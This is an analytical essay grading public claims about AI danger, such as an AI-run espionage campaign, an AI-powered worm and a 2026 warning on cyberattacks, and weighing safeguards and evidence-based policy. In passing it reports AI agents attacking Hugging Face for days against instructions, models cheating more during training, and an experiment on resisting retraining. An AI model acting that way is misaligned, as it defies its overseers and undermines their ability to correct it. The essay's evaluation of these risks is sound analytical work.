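*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examined the theory that AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, then destroy humanity. The paper, dated November 30, 2025, concluded that nobody had observed any of the necessary steps: sustained self-improvement, "autonomous strategic awareness", or lethal misalignment that developers can't correct. El Louadi considered the theory a distraction from job losses, surveillance and the power of a few companies.

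The July attack changed the evidence for some of his statements. He wrote that the record showed no autonomous agency, but the agents in the attack set their own intermediate goals, divided up the work and pursued it for days against instructions. He also saw models' flattery of users as a sign that they defer too much to people, but flattery and cheating can have the same cause, because both can earn a model a higher score. He claimed without a citation that catastrophic failure rates were falling by orders of magnitude every year. OpenAI found that cheating rose during training, which isn't a measure of catastrophic failures but shows that misbehavior can increase as training continues.

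No one has observed lethal AI misalignment that nobody could correct. This has always been weak evidence about superintelligent AI, because no such system has existed to observe. The lack of runaway self-improvement in the 60 years since the idea appeared is also weak evidence against it, because for most of that time no machine could do AI research.

The attack isn't direct evidence about AI self-improvement, but two of El Louadi's arguments about self-improvement were already weak when he made them. He presents a smooth line of "observed" progress as evidence that AI hasn't begun to accelerate its own development. The line was calculated from the growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes smooth progress, so it couldn't have shown an acceleration. He also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a general knowledge test for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025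 while spending rose. By then the best models were scoring around 90%, which left little room for improvement. A better check would measure what share of AI research the models do, and whether progress speeds up as that share grows.

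## Public claims checked against the evidence

Some of El Louadi's reassurances looked wrong within eight months. Warnings can turn out wrong too, and by December 2026 there was enough evidence to judge six well-known claims made between 2019 and August 2026. Four categories of verdict are enough to cover all six claims.

- *Supported*: evidence that outsiders can check makes the claim probable.
- *Partly supported*: such evidence exists for one important part of the claim but not for another.
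- *Unsupported*: the evidence offered doesn't justify the claim, though it may still be true.
- *Not yet decidable*: the harm has not had time to happen, or nobody has measured it.

Claims about what an AI system can do and claims about the danger to the world need to be judged separately, even when they appear in the same announcement.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and listed misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing as examples. It didn't predict a catastrophe, but many headlines called the model too dangerous to release.

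OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's writing but no estimate of how many people would misuse it. Some researchers called the decision to withhold the model a publicity stunt, and it did bring OpenAI a lot of publicity. Others objected that outsiders couldn't check a model they didn't have, and that anyone with enough money could build one. Two recent graduates of Brown University built one in August 2019 with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI replied that withholding the model was an experiment in responsible publication.

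OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller versions to the full model in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size released three months earlier. The last three months of delay therefore withheld only a slight improvement in credibility.

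The evidence supported OpenAI's claim that the model could write plausible false text, but not the suggestion that releasing it would do serious harm. People later used much better models for propaganda and fraud, so OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse but several years early.

### The 80% of ransomware attacks

In an April 2025 working paper, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security attributed 80.83% of the ransomware attacks recorded in 2024 to groups using AI, based on an analysis of more than 2,800 incidents. Two of the four researchers worked at Safe Security, which sells AI products for managing cyber risk.

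The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI without giving evidence. He pointed out that it also described Emotet, a malicious program that had already disappeared, as driven by AI. MIT took the paper down that autumn, and its authors said they were revising it.

The claim was unsupported. Even with good evidence about the groups, the method would have exaggerated AI's role. If a group carried out 300 attacks and used a chatbot only to translate its ransom notes, all 300 would count.

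A similar figure appeared soon afterwards. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) describes a survey in which 84% of ransomware victims reported that criminals had used AI. The headline presents this share of victims as a share of attacks, but the two can differ. If each victim suffered three attacks, and criminals used AI in a random 46% of attacks, 84% of victims would have had at least one attack involving AI.

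According to Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. Victims rarely see the attacker's tools, so it is hard to know how they confirmed this. They can more easily find out how the attacker got in. When Sophos (2026) asked about this, malicious email accounted for 26% of incidents, phishing for 24% and stolen login details for 23%. Criminals may well have written many of those emails with AI, but these figures don't show how many. Even if the 84% figure were right for 2026, it would not support a claim about 2024.

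### An espionage campaign run by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions per campaign.

Anthropic sells the model and favors rules for advanced AI, so the report both advertised its product and supported its politics. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people in order to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta was releasing open models, so he had an interest as well. The report is more credible where Anthropic admitted things against its own interest, including that its safeguards failed to stop the attackers at first and that Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work.

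The most serious complaint was that outsiders couldn't verify any of Anthropic's account of the attack. Security firms usually publish technical traces of an attack, such as the internet addresses it came from, so that others can look for the same intruder. Anthropic published none, though it said it had informed the victims and the authorities. It also first reported that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second.

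The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret. If the AI sent 5,000 requests and people made five decisions, the AI did 99.9% of the work by number of actions, but its share by importance could be less than half.

Some security professionals doubted that attackers could get a model to do so much. That doubt looks much weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days without being told to. METR's investigators examined those agents' records, but nobody outside Anthropic has publicly done the same for the 2025 campaign. The evidence now supports the claim that AI could run most of such an operation, but only partly supports the account of the 2025 campaign.

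### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also claimed that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences "for economies, public safety, and national security."

Anthropic again had a commercial interest in its claims, but this time it gave others more to check. It couldn't describe most of the flaws because they were still unfixed, so it published digital fingerprints of its reports, which would let it prove later that it had written them in April. Mozilla reported the same month that a new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws the model had found. AISI's tests gave further independent support, with the model completing a whole simulated attack in three of ten runs.

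The best-known challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI tools for finding flaws. It gave eight smaller or cheaper models the code containing a flaw that was one of Anthropic's main examples, and all eight recognized it. This suggests the ability to recognize a flaw was less unusual than the announcement implied. But AISLE had picked out the relevant code for the models, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it in a much larger program. The test also didn't cover turning flaws into working attacks, where Mythos Preview's advantage seems to have been largest.

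The evidence therefore supports the claim about the model. The AI critic Gary Marcus titled an essay *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and a reader can agree that the panic was misplaced while still accepting that AI has progressed.

We can't yet tell whether the claim about danger is true. Anthropic gave no probability or date, and it gave access only to companies responsible for important software so that they could repair it first. If few attacks follow, it may be because of those repairs, as with the year 2000 problem. Finding flaws has by itself already caused some disruption. On October 21, 2026, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. But most of the AI-assisted attacks that British officials described that autumn relied on much simpler weaknesses.

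### A worm on a simulated network

In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm that uses an AI model to choose a different way into each machine. They ran it 15 times on a simulated company network of 33 machines. *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in an average week the worm broke into nearly three quarters of them, or about 24, and established itself on nearly two thirds. The worm used a freely available model, so an AI company couldn't have stopped it by refusing requests.

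The researchers concluded that self-sustaining AI threats "are no longer theoretical." Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* quotes a broader statement from their laboratory's website. The statement lists water, food, energy, health care and other systems that depend on computers, then calls the risk "enormous." Academics gain attention and funding from striking results, though these researchers had no obvious product to sell. Their paper had not been peer-reviewed at the time.

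Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security for a living, told Goldman that the targets were deliberately made vulnerable, and that monitoring and other defenses could change the outcome dramatically. He added that the worm has to move large model files between machines, which security staff could notice, though he expects this advantage for defenders to shrink as models get smaller. He still called the work an important warning sign.

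Running the test 15 times reduces the effect of luck but doesn't make one artificial network more like a power company's. The spread in the test, from one machine to 24 in a week, amounts to about 4.6 doublings. At that pace, a worm would need nearly four weeks to reach 200,000 machines, roughly the number WannaCry infected in a few days. But nobody has shown that the pace would hold outside the test, where some networks have no vulnerable machines and people disconnect machines to stop the spread.

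Halstead and Righetti concluded that most attackers lack a powerful exploit for widely used software. The demonstration makes this less reassuring, because a worm that can use many ordinary weaknesses may not need one. The evidence supports the claim about the worm for a weakly defended network. It cannot yet settle the claim about infrastructure, because the test included no power station or waterworks and did not measure harm to the people who depend on them.

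### The warning of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI published an open letter warning that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) reports more than 100 signatories, including AI developers, banks, insurers and security vendors. The letter recommends giving defenders more AI tools and more money, and many of the signatories sell such tools. The banks and insurers have less reason to invent a threat because they have to pay for attacks.

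OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* contains no figures for how far attacks would spread and doesn't specify how long the "limited window" for improving defenses will last. CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* that the window might be only months, but the signatories used the word "months" about the attacks.

A fair test has to allow for growth that was already happening. In February, Palmer (2026) reported in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* that the security company CrowdStrike had counted 89% more AI-enabled attacks in 2025 than in 2024. At that rate, attacks would grow by about 17% in three months, which few people would call "far more widespread".

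Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October for *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). The other figures in the table come from the security company Check Point, as reported in Gibson's *Risky GenAI use and ransomware see a rise in cyberattacks* (2026) and @IT's *ランサムウェア被害は減るどころか過去最多 不正アクセスが相次ぐ影で1063件を記録* (2026).

| Measure for October 2026 | Result | Main weakness |
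|---|---|---|
| Incidents or requests for help at 13 firms | median rise of about two thirds | firms count different things and compare with different periods |
| Severe incidents at one of these firms, Rapid7 | level | one firm's customers |
| Attacks per organization per week | 2,550, up 32% in a year but down 9% in a month | counts attempts, not harm |
| Victims that ransomware groups named online | 1,063, a record, up 35% in a year | leaves out victims the groups didn't name |
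| Share of emails that were phishing | one in 128, down from one in 91 in September | covers only the vendor's customers |

Double counting may explain some of the rise. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June, and a victim that one firm turns away will call another. Most of the firms benefit from reports of high demand. Sophos and Huntress have the same interest but reported no increase in incidents, so their answers deserve extra weight.

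It is harder to say how much of the rise AI caused. One new ransomware group, n0n, uses commercial AI heavily and accounted for 8% of the named victims, or about 85. The yearly increase was about 276 victims, so this group could account for at most about 30% of it, though other groups may use AI less openly.

The best evidence about AI's role comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks after September. Attackers were using cheap open models with free software that lets AI agents search for weak points. The software was originally made for companies to test their own security. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that some attacks led to break-ins and disrupted the victims' work.

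The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the attacks were easy to detect, and it thinks basic security would have prevented nearly all of them. The signatories were right that attacks would spread and about when, but the evidence so far doesn't support their prediction of more sophisticated attacks, unless "sophisticated" only means faster and more persistent.

The letter also named hospitals and water treatment plants as being at risk, but the evidence from October doesn't settle how great that risk is. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, so readers will be able to check the forecast after that time. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* provides a baseline, reporting that the NCSC dealt with 80 nationally significant incidents in the year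 to August 31, 2026, four days after the letter. A much higher count for the following year would strengthen the case for the warning, though it wouldn't show how much of the increase was due to AI.

### An alarm and a reassurance that were both premature

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a warning that the theft signaled a wave of AI hacking. *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (The National, 2026) reported the same day that there was no evidence AI was involved.

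The second report was accurate, but it described only what people knew after one day. Binance published its own findings on November 3. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the hackers infected an employee's computer through a fake job interview, then used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two engineers' devices. Nothing in that account suggests an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself. Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by then, so the lasting loss may be much smaller than the headline figure.

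Other reassuring claims took longer to become outdated. In January 2025, researchers at Sophos reported that most criminals on the forums they watched were not very interested in AI "yet". By late 2026, that finding was badly out of date.

### Where the errors were

| Claim | What AI can do | Harm or danger in the world | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | supported | unsupported | date and scale |
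| 80% of ransomware attacks (2025) | – | unsupported | how often criminals used AI |
| Espionage campaign (2025) | supported since July 2026 | partly supported | a precise share that nobody could check |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | supported | not yet decidable | none established; no probability or date |
| Adaptive worm (June 2026) | supported on a weak network | not yet decidable | a jump in scale from 33 machines to infrastructure |
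| Attacks spreading within months (August 2026) | – | partly supported | sophistication |

The problems with the six claims were in how likely the harm was, how large it would be, and how much of it AI was causing. None failed mainly because the AI was less capable than its makers said. The reassurances that failed did so mostly because sceptics underestimated what AI could do or how soon criminals would use it. Six famous claims are too few, and too carefully chosen, to give a general rate of error. But they suggest that it helps to ask people who warn of harm how likely and how large it would be, and people who offer reassurance how recent their evidence is.

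### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Critics often accuse people who warn about AI of raising false alarms. One version of this accusation is that people have always expected new technology to end the world, with trains and electricity as the usual examples. These examples are a poor guide to claims about extinction because the fears were of local harm. Victorians worried that railway travel caused madness, and New Yorkers in the 1880s worried about overhead wires, which did kill people. The fear that a particle collider would destroy the Earth is a closer match, but most physicists dismissed it, whereas many leading AI researchers share the fear about AI.

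The second version is that safety advocates have already predicted AI catastrophes that didn't happen. Critics who make this charge rarely cite a specific prediction. Neither the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on new models nor that year's extinction statement contained a date for a disaster. Hinton predicted in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, and nobody can call that prediction wrong until 2043. Most of the six claims above came from companies rather than campaigners.

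This defense is weaker than it sounds, because the passage of time can't disprove a prediction that has no date. Some advocates also proposed strict rules for models that turned out to be fairly harmless. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed outside audits and a readiness to halt development for models trained with about 10²³ or more computing operations. Meta had released a model above that level that summer, and no catastrophe followed. The defenders reply, correctly, that a precaution isn't a prediction, but proposing such a costly precaution implied a judgement about risk.

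A popular social media account also exaggerated the result of an experiment that tested whether a model would resist retraining. It presented the result as a company catching its AI trying to steal its own weights, and left out that researchers had set up the situation. One of the researchers tried to correct the impression.

The evidence therefore supports the charge that some safety advocates have exaggerated the danger of existing models, but not the stronger charge that safety advocates have a long record of failed predictions of catastrophe.

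A run of warnings without a disaster is weak evidence against people who said each disaster was unlikely. If someone issues six independent warnings and each has a 5% chance of coming true, there is a 74% chance that none will, compared with less than 2% if each has a 50% chance.

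## Deciding what to do when the evidence is weak

Companies and governments often have to act before anyone knows whether a warning is right. Their decision should depend on how likely the danger is, but public statements usually report only whether tests showed the danger, couldn't rule it out, or found no danger. These are different findings, and none of them gives a probability.

Suppose a company decides that a model is dangerous if it completes a simulated attack more than 20% of the time.

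| Test result | Compatible success rates | What the company can say |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 35–93% | the test has shown the danger |
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% | the test can't rule it out |
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% | the test found no danger, but can't rule it out |
| 0 of 30 | 0–12% | the test has ruled it out, for this task and budget |

After ten failures, the company can say that it found no danger, and a critic can say that the company can't rule danger out. Both statements are correct, but they would also be correct if the company had run no tests.

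UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes a recent filing in which the company said that none of its current models had been found to exceed its threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". This is weaker than saying that no model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic was still evaluating the data and admitted that it had not always noticed such accelerations immediately.

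### Classifying a model as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards to prevent it from helping with biological and similar weapons, and called the step provisional. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for those safeguards, but could no longer rule that out. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

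Treating a model as having a dangerous capability when tests can't rule it out is reasonable while the evidence is incomplete, since a proper trial with people can take longer than a model stays current. But the same label then covers both models with a proven capability and models that nobody could clear. The words "treated as" usually indicate a precaution. The precaution also tends to become permanent, because a company that can't clear one model will rarely be able to clear a better one with the same tests.

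On August 7, 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, its highest level, as a precaution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Experts working with Astra then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra had reached Critical.

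To meet the definition of Critical, a model must do this in "many" such systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. One browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many", and Irregular found that Astra's successes didn't extend to fully hardened targets. More evidence came in November with a related model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity. Mozilla's rating is useful because it comes from outside OpenAI.

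Showing that a model has a capability doesn't determine what to do about it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back a large training run until August 28, and released Astra on September 3. OpenAI both wrote the rule and decided that the safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that framework, had already objected that the company had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

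But OpenAI did accept drawbacks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defense.

### Capability thresholds and harm thresholds

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model is expected to add. Anterola and colleagues collected the wording of the companies' cyber attack thresholds in July 2026, and OpenAI applied the same definition of Critical to Astra in September.

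| Company and level | What triggers it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | capability |
| OpenAI, Critical | the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carries out new attacks from a general goal | capability |
| Google DeepMind | the model helps enough with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | expected harm |
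| Anthropic | no cyber threshold in its February 2026 policy | – |

The same model can therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. A capability threshold is easier to check, because testers can apply it before release without knowing how many criminals would use the model. But it can require costly safeguards against a capability that adds little harm, and it can miss a weaker model that helps millions of people commit fraud.

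A harm threshold is set in terms of what people care about, but applying it requires estimates of the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage they would do. The expected harm also depends on who gets access to the model. Anterola and colleagues calculate that safeguards would have to cut exposure to a model like Mythos Preview to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure exposure, an auditor would need to know how much harmful use gets past all of OpenAI's layers of protection together. The 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse is not that figure, because OpenAI has other layers and not every criminal would try such methods.

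The choice of baseline also affects when a threshold applies. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A new model could cross it without adding anything to what free models already offer, so the threshold can overstate the marginal risk of one release. But comparing each model with its competitors' latest models can understate the risk, since every company could then weaken its standards a little at a time.

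Anterola and colleagues suggest using estimates of harm to choose which capability should trigger safeguards, and then testing for that capability. This seems the best compromise, provided someone revises that choice when the estimates change.

### What reviewers think of the companies' estimates

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

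The reviewers work at SaferAI, which promotes numerical risk models, so their criteria favor the approach they recommend. They also scored what the policies promise rather than what the companies do, and some policies have changed since. Still, a company that combined the best practices from all the policies would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

Vague wording can also protect a company legally. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but it is hard to show that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

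Anthropic's newer reports argue directly about harm. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that expected harm from known misalignment (its models' tendencies to act against their developers' intentions) is low. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's agreement is best cited alongside its doubts about the method.

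More independent checking may follow. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organizations would work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

### A $100 million safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and protects against a $10 billion loss. It is worth buying if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than one percentage point, because

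0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

A safeguard's value depends on how many percentage points it takes off the chance of catastrophe. One that halves the chance is worth $100 million only if the chance was above 2% to begin with, and one that cuts it by a tenth is worth that much only if the chance was above 10%.

Now suppose the chance is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, and the safeguard would halve it. The average benefit then ranges from $5 million to $500 million.

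| Cost of the safeguard | If the chance is 0.1% | If the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | worth buying | worth buying |
| $100 million | not worth buying | worth buying |
| $1 billion | not worth buying | not worth buying |

The uncertainty matters only for safeguards that cost between $5 million and $500 million. For the $100 million safeguard, the answer depends on how likely each part of the range is. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the average is 5.05% and the benefit is about $252 million. If the chance is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, the average is 2.15% and the benefit is $107 million, just above the cost. Someone who used 1%, the geometric mean of the two ends, would estimate the benefit at $50 million and wrongly reject the safeguard.

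If the true chance must be one of the two end values, the safeguard is worth buying when the higher value is more than about 19% likely to be the right one. A buyer can therefore decide without knowing the true chance.

### When the harm can't be undone

The calculation assumes that the whole $10 billion is lost once something goes wrong. If people could notice the harm early and limit the loss to $1 billion, the safeguard would have to lower the chance of harm by ten percentage points instead of one. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. The same capability can therefore justify stronger precautions before an open release.

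Some losses also continue for years. If the harm cost $10 billion a year for ten years and nobody could stop it, lowering its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would be enough, before discounting future costs.

Extinction is harder to put into such a calculation. If it counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it justifies unlimited spending. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. One way to avoid the problem is to compare how much each precaution would lower the total risk of extinction from all causes for the same money. Spending on AI risk must then be weighed against spending on nuclear war and pandemics, so the probability of each matters again.

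Precautions can be hard to undo too. A law may stay in force long after the reason for it has gone, and a research project that loses its funding may never restart. This favors temporary measures with a review date. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic delayed its development of new models by six weeks and that the arrangement will last until January. The company will then assess its progress and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied.

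### Paying for a better estimate

A cheap test can be worth more than the safeguard. Suppose the buyer thinks the chance of the loss is either 10% or 0.1%, with a 15% probability that it is 10%. The safeguard's average benefit is then $79 million, so it isn't worth paying $100 million for it yet.

A perfect test would find the higher value in 15% of cases. The buyer would then spend $100 million to get a benefit of $500 million, a gain of $400 million. Averaged over all cases, the test is worth up to $60 million. A test that missed half of the dangerous cases but never gave a false alarm would still be worth $30 million.

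A test is useful here only if its result could change the decision. In the table above, there is no reason to delay the $1 million safeguard for more research, or to pay for research before rejecting the $1 billion one. The test also has to finish before the harm is likely to happen. Precautionary classification can help by keeping temporary safeguards in place while testing continues.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

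In a 2025 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI policy should be based on evidence and help produce more of it. They proposed encouraging companies to test models before release, making companies disclose more about safety, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence can make governments systematically neglect some risks. Companies control much of the information, and some harms are easier to measure than others. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and his colleagues proposed that the first aim of AI rules should be to find and study risks.

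Both sides want laws that produce information, so their positions are closer than they sound. Bommasani and Casper were in the same writing group for the survey by Bengio and colleagues. The survey describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, but recommends no specific policy. The harder question is how strong the evidence must be before a government imposes costly restrictions.

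No single standard of evidence can suit every decision, because cheap measures need much less evidence than expensive ones. The $100 million safeguard is worth buying once the higher value has a probability of about 19%. An official who waits for 95% confidence may reject it for years when it would be worth buying, which is the danger Casper and his colleagues describe. But an official who acts whenever nobody can rule out the higher value might buy it at a probability of 2%, spending $100 million for an average benefit of $15 million.

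A government also has to justify restrictions to the people they burden, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress. That is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents.

Some measures are worthwhile under almost any estimate of the risk. Backups protect a hospital from ordinary ransomware even if AI adds nothing to the threat, and better ventilation and disease surveillance help against natural epidemics. Incident reports would help show whether sceptics or alarmists are right. The essay on existential risk probabilities favors measures of this kind, and one reader replied that they should also help if the risk is high. Governments can start with the cheap measures, but they still have to decide whether those are enough.

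### A form for reporting a verdict

A verdict should include what it depends on, so that others can correct it. The example below covers a claim about Astra. The range in the example is a rough judgement for illustration.

| Part of the verdict | Example, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | During 2027, public access to GPT-6 Astra will lead to a cyberattack that causes over $1 billion in damage and would not have happened without it |
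| Evidence for the capability | strong for some software, mostly from OpenAI's own tests |
| Evidence that attackers can use it | weak; the public version has safeguards, and outsiders can't easily measure how much gets past them |
| Evidence for the scale | WannaCry and NotPetya each cost about $1 billion or more, without modern AI |
| Weakest link | whether attackers would get help from Astra that other tools don't already give them |
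| Range | 0.1% to 10% |
| What would raise it | an independent test in which attackers of ordinary skill get past the safeguards; a serious attack traced to the model |
| What would lower it | a similar test in which they fail; repairs to the software that Astra can attack |
| Date to look again | end of April 2027 |

The top of the range assumes that attacks this costly already happen about once every five years and that Astra increases that rate by half. The bottom assumes that the safeguards work well and that most attackers have other tools. Readers who disagree can change these assumptions without redoing the whole estimate. This claim belongs in the "not yet decidable" category used for the six public claims.

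The review date depends on how quickly the evidence becomes outdated. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, an open-weight model might match Astra by April, and its users could remove the safeguards. The claim about Astra would then matter less than a claim about the open-weight model.

If nothing has happened by the end of April, the range should hardly change, because four months is too short a record.
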